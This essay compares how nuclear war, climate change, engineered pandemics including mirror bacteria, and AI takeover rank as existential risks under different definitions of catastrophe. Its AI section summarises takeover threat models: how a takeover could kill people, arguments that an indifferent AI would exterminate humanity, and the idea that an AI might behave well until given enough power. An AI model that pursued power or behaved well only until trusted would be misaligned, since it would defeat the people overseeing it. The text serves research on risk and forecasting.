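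Farming began only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. The worst of a nuclear winter would pass in about a decade, though the oceans might take longer to recover. Warming from carbon dioxide lasts for thousands of years. If climate change brought down civilisation, the survivors would therefore have to rebuild in the same conditions that had destroyed it, while the survivors of a nuclear war would mostly return to something like the old climate.

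**Repeated collapse.** A society that recovers also regains the means to destroy itself. Let *f* be the chance that a collapse is never followed by recovery, and *c* the chance that a rebuilt civilisation collapses again before it becomes safe. If both stay the same in every round, the total chance *F* of permanent failure satisfies:

*F* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *c* × *F*

This gives *F* = *f* / (1 − (1 − *f*) × *c*). If *f* is 5% and half of all rebuilt civilisations collapse again, *F* is about 10%. If nine in ten collapse again, *F* is 34%. The true figure could be higher, since each rebuilding would use up more coal, or lower, if people learned from earlier disasters.

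Ord, the most definite of the optimists, said in his 2024 talk that there was no solid story about how a war with current arsenals could permanently end civilisation, though he expected arsenals to grow. Haydn Belfield, who studies collapse and existential risk, warns against treating recovery as nearly certain. The evidence supports his caution, even if recovery is the most likely outcome, because past societies recovered with help from neighbours that had not collapsed, or at least with untouched resources nearby, and there is no precedent for the collapse of a global industrial civilisation.

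### What the chance of recovery does to the ranking

Under the potential-based definition, a hazard can do permanent damage by killing everyone or by causing a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Its existential risk from these two routes is:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(collapse) × P(no recovery, given collapse)

"Collapse" here means a collapse that leaves survivors, so no disaster is counted as both a collapse and an extinction. The formula omits disasters that ruin the future without causing either, such as a permanent dictatorship.

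Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of causing a collapse and almost no chance of causing extinction directly. The second column of the table below shows its existential risk for three assumed chances of non-recovery. The other two columns show the formula's results for the tournament superforecasters' medians for 2100, counting every mass-death catastrophe with survivors as a collapse.

| Chance of no recovery | Hazard with a 5% chance of collapse | Nuclear weapons, from superforecasters' medians | AI, from superforecasters' medians |
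|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.04% | 1.26% |

The risk in the second column is fifty times higher in the last row than in the first, although the probability of war is the same. AI ranks above nuclear weapons in the first two rows and below them in the third. The order changes when the chance of no recovery passes about 14%.

These comparisons overstate the risk from nuclear weapons relative to AI in two ways. A disaster that kills 10% of people may not bring down civilisation, so the nuclear figures, which depend more on such disasters than the AI figures do, are too high. The AI figures omit takeovers that leave most people alive. An AI that had caused a collapse might also prevent anyone from rebuilding.

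Nuclear war could not rank first under Ord's estimates for the other hazards. He gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance, so even if civilisation were certain never to recover from one, the existential risk would be half his figure for AI. Nuclear war would rank above engineered pandemics only if the chance of no recovery were above two thirds, and Ord put that chance at 2%.

Someone who is unsure about recovery should average the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose they give an 80% chance that the optimists are right and non-recovery has a probability of 1%, and a 20% chance that the right figure is 50%. The average is 10.8%, more than ten times the optimists' figure. Modest doubt about recovery is therefore enough to move nuclear war well up the list.

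The same calculation for climate change requires a probability of collapse, which nobody has estimated well. If the chance of collapse were 1% and the chance of not recovering from it were 10%, the result would be 0.1%, the same as Ord's figure. Because the warming would outlast the collapse, the chance of no recovery could reasonably be higher than it is for nuclear war.

### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

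Ord defines an existential risk factor as anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use war between great powers as an example. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future, but it could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or to develop worse ones.

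Climate change may also increase other risks. Droughts and failed harvests could increase tension between nuclear-armed neighbours that share rivers, such as India and Pakistan. Animals that move as the climate warms can bring diseases with them. A government dealing with constant floods and fires has less money and attention for preventing pandemics, and a hotter world with smaller food reserves would be less able to cope with any other shock.

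Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming raises the chance of a collapse from nuclear war from 5% to 6%, and that the chance of never recovering from a collapse is 10%. The existential risk from nuclear war then rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, and this increase of 0.1 percentage points equals Ord's whole estimate for climate change. If warming also makes recovery harder and raises the chance of no recovery to 12%, the risk rises to 0.72%, an increase of 0.22 percentage points, which more than doubles the effect of climate change.

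A list of separate hazards hides climate change's effect on the risk of nuclear war, because the extra risk is counted under nuclear war. Climate change then looks like a minor danger even if preventing it would also prevent some of those wars. A donor who reads only the climate entry would underestimate what cutting emissions achieves.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked a group of experts how much climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts agreed that it had some influence but considered poverty, weak governments and other causes much more important. They were judging civil conflict, so their view may have little bearing on nuclear war, but it is still some reason not to assume the increase from 5% to 6% in the example.

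Counting risk factors also means that the contributions of all hazards and factors can add up to more than the total risk. If a drought helps to start a nuclear war, preventing either the drought or the war would have prevented the catastrophe, so the full risk counts toward both. The contributions still show how much each kind of prevention could reduce the risk, but they can't be read as shares of one total, as the rows of Ord's table can.

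## Where do engineered pandemics rank under each definition?

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Ord gave them a 3.3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by about 2120, which is 330 times higher. His estimate is 26 times higher than the superforecasters' for AI and less than twice as high for nuclear war. No other major hazard has as large a ratio between the two estimates as engineered pathogens.

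### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Ord's estimate covers about 100 years and the superforecasters' covers 78. If the risk is the same every year, the longer period would make Ord's estimate only about 1.3 times as high. His definition could explain much more of the difference, because it also counts pandemics that people survive but civilisation never recovers from.

Hadshar reports that the superforecasters also gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table extends their figures to 100 years and converts them into estimates of existential catastrophe, assuming different chances that civilisation never recovers from such a pandemic.

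| Chance of no recovery | Existential risk implied by the superforecasters' figures | How many times higher Ord's estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013% | 260 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 29 |
| 50% | 0.52% | 6 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 3 |

Even if every such pandemic permanently ruined humanity's future, Ord's estimate would still be three times as high as the superforecasters'. The differences in definition and time window therefore can't explain the whole gap, unless the superforecasters also expected many pandemics that end civilisation while killing fewer than 10% of people. They and Ord probably disagree about how likely a catastrophic engineered pandemic is.

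When experts define catastrophe differently, they also seem to disagree more than they actually do. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's estimate with a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but possible. The two views are compatible if most of the pandemics counted in Ord's estimate would leave survivors.

### Who would start one

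Much of the disagreement about probability probably comes from beliefs about deliberate attack, although neither Ord nor the superforecasters published a separate figure for it. Ord argues that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but that the chance of finding one among those who could do it grows as the skills spread. If each capable person has an independent probability *p* of wanting to, the chance that at least one of *N* capable people does is:

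P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in a million (all numbers here are invented). The chance is then 0.1% with 1,000 capable people and almost 10% with 100,000. The result depends heavily on *p* and the number of capable people, and nobody knows either. Even someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may well fail.

At least one group has had this motive. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and later carried out nerve-agent attacks. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had succeeded, the result might not have counted as extinction in the tournament, where the threshold was 5,000 survivors.

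Governments have had far more resources than cults, and several ran large biological weapons programmes. But a government presumably wants its own population to survive, so its weapons are more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

A pandemic could also start by accident. Ord thinks pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise, and that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid began that way. An accidental pandemic would usually start in one place, with a pathogen that nobody had designed to kill everyone. Someone who worries mainly about accidents may therefore expect terrible pandemics but very little extinction risk.

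### Why pandemics leave survivors

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The worst known epidemics did not come close. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas may have killed 90% of the indigenous people, who had no previous exposure to them. A pandemic that killed 90% of people today would leave about 800 million survivors.

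Several things protect the rest:

- **Limits on spread.** An epidemic shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which happens as the disease runs out of people to infect. In the standard textbook model, a disease whose first cases each infect three others dies out after infecting about 94% of the population. Even if it killed everyone it infected, nearly 500 million people would be left.
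- **Isolation.** The textbook model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but remote communities have little contact with anyone else and others can close their borders.
- **Immunity.** People vary genetically and have had different infections, so the same disease rarely affects everyone equally. Survivors often become immune, and vaccines can protect people who have not caught it.
- **Changed behaviour.** People avoid one another once they know that a disease is deadly, and the deadlier it is, the more reason they have to do so.

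Deliberate design could weaken some of these protections. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which a disease spreads to most of humanity before anyone has symptoms, so people have no reason to isolate themselves. Several releases could start outbreaks in many places at once, which would leave less time to close borders and put more strain on medical supplies. But even a stealthy disease released in many places might not reach people who have no contact with the outside world, and there could be enough of them to keep the species going.

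An organism that ordinary immunity does not recognise and that can live without human hosts would be a much greater threat to the last survivors. Until recently, few people had considered whether anyone could create one.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both. It does not exist, and evolution could not produce it from existing life, but scientists might eventually be able to make it.

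In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) focused on mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they may respond weakly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. The same weakness might exist in other animals and in plants.

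Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore build up in soil and water and infect people repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought drugs and resistant crops could protect only some people and places, because nobody could treat the whole biosphere.

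Mirror bacteria matter for the extinction-only ranking because they might overcome all four protections at once. They would not die out when people became scarce, because they could live in other hosts or in the environment. Wind, water and animals might carry them to isolated groups, and survivors could not avoid them by avoiding one another. The loss of crops and livestock could starve people who escaped infection. None of this requires anyone to intend extinction, so an accident might be enough.

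But the evidence is thin. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the technical report behind the warning uses words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Some sugars that help immune systems tell friend from foe already vary in handedness between species.

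Scientists at a workshop in September 2025 also disagreed about the danger from mirror organisms. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants asked whether the organisms could survive in nature and whether they could compete with ordinary microbes for food. One speaker said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking.

Even a small chance that someone releases mirror bacteria could change the ranking. The superforecasters made their estimates two years before the warning, so few of them are likely to have considered mirror life. If the chance of a release by 2100 were 1%, and a release had about a 6% chance of causing extinction, engineered organisms would tie with nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' list. If the chance of extinction after a release were 37%, they would tie with AI. Nobody has good evidence for the chance of a release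 or the chance that one would cause extinction. The main reason to take these probabilities seriously is that so many specialists, including former enthusiasts, could not find a convincing reason for reassurance.

### What scientists and governments have done since

Scientists and funders broadly agree that nobody should create mirror life without strong new evidence that it would be safe. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement to that effect, several American funders refused to support such work, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away on current trends.

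In February 2026, the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* called catastrophic harm from mirror life plausible and said treatment options would be limited. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warned of a catastrophic threat to humanity in some scenarios and called for an international forum to agree on red lines.

The strongest national measure so far is probably the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would need further legislation. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, from Britain's main public research funder, lists mirror life among the kinds of research that need safeguards but does not prohibit it.

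Most of these bodies want research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting medicines. The difficulty is deciding which steps between making a molecule and making an organism to forbid.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. Some people might still try to make one because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks or want a weapon. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life and work with China on shared restraint. Some cooperation has begun. The four co-chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations, include the heads of the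 European Research Council and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute.

### Does AI make misuse more likely?

AI could increase biological risk in two ways, which affect different rankings. Chatbots could help less skilled people do what experts can already do. That would increase *N* in the formula above and raise the risk of mass death. Specialised tools could also help experts design organisms more dangerous than any that exist now, which would matter more for extinction risk.

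Evidence for the first effect comes partly from AI companies' own tests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The companies could no longer demonstrate that their models were safe by showing that they lacked dangerous knowledge. How much an attacker would gain remains unclear from these decisions, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

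The evidence for the second effect was weaker in 2025. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that biological AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. AI has improved a lot since then, so this finding now offers little reassurance. The new American policy sets up a government group to monitor AI in biology but does not generally prohibit purely computational research.

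The risks from AI and engineered pandemics also overlap. Hadshar reports that tournament forecasters saw biological weapons as one way AI might cause a catastrophe. If an AI system released a pathogen, forecasters could count the deaths under AI, under engineered pathogens or under both. Some of the risk that puts AI first on the extinction list may therefore be pandemic risk, which better defences against disease would reduce.

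### Where pandemics rank

Under a collapse-based definition, pandemics rank high. The superforecasters' combined estimate for mass death from natural and engineered pathogens is close to their estimate for AI, though less than half their estimate for nuclear weapons. Engineered pathogens alone rank slightly below natural ones. The combined estimate is more useful for setting priorities, since vaccines and early detection work against both.

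A pandemic could also cause a collapse without killing that many people. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing. Ord says Covid killed more than 25 million people. That passes Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths, but it is only about 0.3% of humanity, and essential services mostly kept running.

Under the **extinction-only definition**, the rank of engineered pandemics is disputed. The superforecasters put them third, after AI and nuclear weapons. On Ord's figures, they would rank second or even first if most of the pandemics he counts killed everyone. For ordinary pathogens, the superforecasters' order seems more convincing, because so many separate protections would have to fail before everyone died. Mirror life is the best reason to doubt that order.

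**Potential-based definition.** The rank depends on how likely civilisation is to recover. A pandemic would leave farms, machines, libraries and the climate intact, so survivors should find it easier to rebuild than after a nuclear war. If civilisation had a 10% chance of never recovering from a nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply that the chance for an engineered pandemic would have to be about 58% for the two existential risks to be equal. A chance that high is hard to believe for a disease that dies out, but much easier to believe for mirror bacteria that stay in the soil and keep killing crops.

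## Does AI takeover rank first under every definition?

Warnings about AI often conflate three events: AI systems take control of the world, a large share of humanity dies, and everyone dies. The extinction-only definition of catastrophe depends on everyone dying, the collapse-based definition depends mainly on mass death, and the potential-based definition depends mainly on a permanent loss of control.

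News coverage in September 2026 mixed human extinction with AI takeover. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The takeover Amodei described might kill nobody, so it is a different event from the extinction in Hubinger's estimate.

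As with other hazards, the extinction risk from an AI takeover is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies. Under the other two definitions, the second factor is either the chance that a large share of people die or the chance that most of the future's value is lost.

### How a takeover could kill people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how deadly a takeover would be. He assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. His expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time, and he gives a 25% chance that everyone dies. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

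He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The struggle for power | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Industrial growth afterwards | 25% | 15% |
| Deliberate killing for its own sake | 8% | 4% |

An AI trying to take over might kill people during the struggle to make victory more certain, or afterwards because survivors could still threaten it. Weaker systems have more reason to do this than very powerful ones, which could win without killing people. Several failed attempts might also kill many people before one succeeds. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to limit the killing.

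AI systems with no hostility toward people could still kill them by building factories and power plants so quickly that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI systems had no reason at all to prevent it. Deliberate killing seems less likely to him, but it might happen if training left an AI with strange preferences about humans, who feature heavily in its training data.

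The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average roughly half of humanity dies (25% + 75% × 35%).

The estimate for industrial growth is this low because an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. It might have picked up such a preference in training, or it might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward it for sparing us.

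Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive of this kind, and a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough to save people. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be racing against rival AI systems, or never act on a motive so weak. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that a weak motive is enough gives a 68% chance that people survive the industrial growth because of one. He raises this to about 75% to allow for stronger motives and for AI systems that do not want rapid growth.

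Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if literally everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover, while the forecasting tournament's threshold was a fall below 5,000 people by 2100. If an AI kept 3,000 people alive in a shelter, humanity would be extinct under the tournament's definition but not under Greenblatt's. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so heavily, without their consent, that they become someone else, even though a census of living humans would include them.

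### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think extinction is by far the most likely result. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's position that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build AI far beyond human ability with anything like current methods.

Soares (2023) sets out the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people could still kill them. It could use the energy in plants and animals, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could become a rival, so killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

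This argument applies even if an AI could spare people at little loss to itself, because it would still need a reason to do so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth's sunlight would lose an AI about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. He could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he too would need a reason.

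This is right, and Greenblatt agrees that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, but they disagree about whether an AI would be wholly indifferent. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack even a tiny concern for the civilisation that made it.

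In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would learn to care about people from its training data. Even if it did, they argue, very few ways of caring about people lead to a good future. An AI might redesign people to suit its tastes, as conservationists might remove parasites from nature. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity.

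These examples weaken the hope of a good life after a takeover more than the hope of survival, because in most of them some kind of people stay alive, at least for a while.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. If the chance is 12% and a weak motive still fails a fifth of the time, people survive the industrial growth for this reason in only about 10% of takeovers instead of 68%. Most of the disagreement about extinction can come from this one number, and there is no direct evidence for any value of it. The behaviour of current AI systems is only weak evidence, because an AI that has all the power may act differently from one in training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for making untestable claims. That is a fair reason to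 distrust near-certainty about extinction, but Greenblatt's 85% is just as hard to test.

In his replies to Christiano, Soares said he was not highly confident that humanity would be left without even a small future, perhaps in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about this because it mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe. The potential-based definition therefore captures his main concern, on which he and Greenblatt largely agree.

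### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin thinks an average of 50% is misleading because a superintelligent AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and outcomes in which the AI keeps a tiny number of people in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

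Levin argues that an intermediate death toll is unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and an AI that had to defeat them would probably go on to kill everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin also draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers but not others.

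The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all sit in the same aircraft, while people live all over the world in very different conditions. The point about resistance is better, since an AI that cared enough about people to spare them after a war would also have had a reason to avoid a bloody war. But a weak AI might kill billions because it could not be sure of winning otherwise, then stop once it was safe, leaving a death toll between almost no one and everyone.

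If Levin is right, AI is nearly as likely to cause extinction as to cause mass death. By his estimates, at least 78% of AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity would end in extinction or a human zoo. The superforecasters' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply 18%.

Greenblatt thinks moderate changes in any of these estimates should hardly alter what people do, and Levin agrees. Greenblatt writes that it should make little difference whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humans lose control either way and the future is probably much worse. This is convincing for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future. But under an extinction-only definition, moving from 10% to 90% multiplies the risk from AI takeover by nine, which is enough to change its rank. Counting deaths could also make different projects look useful, since some measures might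 save lives during failed takeover attempts without preventing a later takeover.

### What past cases suggest

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff instead looked for reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the arrival of AI more capable than people. Forecasters use the frequency of disaster within a reference class as a starting point for their estimates.

One class consists of inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, but a record of zero does not prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule under which, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is:

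0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimate is about 6% if seven earlier inventions count as threatening, but only 0.6% if eighty do. Another class covers species that met a newly intelligent competitor, as many large animals met humans. On average, about 7% of species died out in these cases, though individual estimates range from zero to 67%. A third class, of known threats such as asteroids and biological attacks, gives an estimate of only about 0.005%.

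The average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how one combines the classes. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, partly from the shares that governments and companies hold today. Those averages are between 16% and 26%.

A share of resources is not a probability of takeover. An AI that held a fifth of the world's wealth would not rule the world, and it might even make people better off. Freitas-Groff also warns that the exercise is rough and depends on many judgement calls. But the lowest average for control is four times the highest average for extinction, so the historical cases support the view that loss of control is much more likely than extinction. They do not support the view that loss of control would nearly always end in extinction.

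### AI's rank under each definition

The table shows how likely a takeover has to be for AI to rank first. It uses Greenblatt's estimates for what happens after a takeover and the superforecasters' 2022 medians for nuclear weapons, the largest non-AI risk in their forecasts.

| Definition | Share of takeovers that count | Risk from nuclear weapons by 2100 | Chance of takeover needed for first place |
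|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only | 25% | 0.074% | 0.3% |
| Collapse-based (more than 10% of people die) | At least 44% | 4% | At most 9% |
| Potential-based | 100%, if the future under AI is nearly worthless | 0.47%, if there is a 10% chance of no recovery | 0.5% |

Greenblatt does not say how often a takeover would kill more than a tenth of humanity, but his average death toll of half of humanity implies that at least 44% of takeovers would. That is the share that would have to kill everyone if all other takeovers killed exactly 10% of people. The tournament also required the deaths to happen within five years, so slower deaths would raise the 9% threshold.

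The probability of AI takeover therefore has to be about thirty times as high for it to rank first for mass death as for it to rank first for extinction. This fits the tournament results. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. If all of that came from takeovers and a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, the chance of a takeover would be about 1.5%. That is enough to rank first under the extinction-only and potential-based definitions, but it doesn't guarantee first place under the collapse-based one. In the superforecasters' direct forecasts of mass death, AI came second to nuclear weapons. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, which under the same assumptions implies a 12% chance of takeover. That puts AI first against the same rival risks under all three definitions.

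On Ord's figures, if only a quarter of AI takeovers kill everyone, more than three quarters of the engineered pandemics he counts would have to kill everyone for pandemics to be the greater extinction risk. That share is hard to believe, given how many protections the last survivors have.

The ranking of risks by their chance of causing mass death has probably changed since 2022. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated in May and June how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. AI must then rank first, because all the other hazards together make up only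 a third. In the slow case, AI's share was about 30%, so nuclear war could still rank first.

The slow case, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, looks increasingly unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. By late 2026, AI agents were already often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But the rapid case, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, requires far more progress, so the outcome may well fall between the two.

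These forecasts cover every catastrophe that AI causes directly, including accidents and misuse. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. A high rank for AI on the mass-death list therefore doesn't mean that AI takeover ranks high.

Switching from the extinction-only definition to the potential-based one raises the counted risk of AI takeover the most, because takeovers that kill no one then count in full. By Greenblatt's figures, three quarters of takeovers leave some people alive, so the switch can multiply the risk by four. The counted risk from nuclear war also rises, but only to the extent that civilisation fails to recover.

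### What could push AI out of first place

Sceptics who see a very low chance of takeover can no longer rely on what AI is unable to do. Their best argument now is that being capable doesn't by itself give an AI power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate species. An AI can be brilliant at research or programming and still control nothing until companies, armies and governments put it in charge of something. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to happen slowly, and think people can keep AI under control even if its aims are imperfect.

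Events in 2026 give this argument some support, since people still decided who could use the world's most capable AI. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and in June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's newest models. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

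The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the claim that control is enough. The 2026 restrictions are a limited test, because the models did not resist them. An AI that wanted power could behave well until people gave it enough responsibility, and competing companies have strong reasons to keep giving it more. The argument from control is still a good reason to put the chance of takeover well below Hubinger's or Christiano's figures. If it lowers the chance to 2%, nuclear war probably leads the mass-death list again. But AI stays first on the other two lists unless the chance falls to about 0.5% or less, and a figure that low requires much more confidence in human institutions than their record justifies.

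Another sceptical argument affects only the rankings by deaths. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objects that even an AI with superhuman intelligence and a motive would need a way to kill every human, and that nobody has convincingly explained how it would. This is a reason to lower the estimated share of takeovers that end in extinction, but not the probability of a takeover, so AI's rank under the potential-based definition stays the same.

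An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. An AI could keep everyone alive with less than a billionth of the resources within its reach and take the rest for itself. Under Greaves's 90% threshold, a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe unless it leaves more than a tenth of the future's expected value. If value is proportional to resources, people would need more than a tenth of the resources. Someone who thinks a few billion people living well on Earth is already most of what matters would accept far less. The AI systems' own lives might also have value, which could make up for some of the loss.

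If half of all AI takeovers turned out well enough not to count as catastrophes, the chance of takeover needed to rank AI above nuclear war would rise only from 0.5% to 0.9%. The superforecasters' implied chance of 1.5% would still put AI first. At 1.5%, AI would lose first place only if more than about two thirds of takeovers turned out that well.

Counting lost potential also makes AI-enabled dictatorship a stronger rival to AI takeover. A dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever could destroy as much of the future's value as a rebellious AI, also without mass killing. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing everyone. Some specialists give such dangers similar weight. In a poll of 16 people at the February 2026 summit on existential risk, AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked as the top priority, ahead of AI systems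 that seek power for themselves. The respondents were ranking where a talented person should work, so the result may reflect how neglected the problem is as much as how likely it is. Humans could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Neither danger appears on a list that counts only deaths, so a forecaster who moves from extinction to lost potential must estimate both before concluding that AI takeover still ranks first.

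## Is it a catastrophe if AI successors replace humanity?

In an AI succession, AI systems replace humans, by force or by consent, and carry civilisation on. Under an extinction-only definition, a complete succession is the worst possible outcome, however gentle, because no humans are left. Under Bostrom's or Greaves's definition, the same event may not be a catastrophe.

Greaves argues that replacement need not be a catastrophe if the successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as we are. She adds that even machines that felt nothing could take over without catastrophe if they then created many other beings with good lives. Ord's definition is similar because he would count any new moral agents that people create as part of "humanity".

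People who fear "the end of humanity" may therefore fear different losses. A plague that killed everyone would end both our species and intelligent life on Earth. If unfeeling machines replaced us, intelligence would continue, but nobody would experience anything the machines achieved. If conscious machines with good lives replaced us, the world would lose *Homo sapiens* but might keep most of what Greaves thinks matters.

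### The argument for stepping aside

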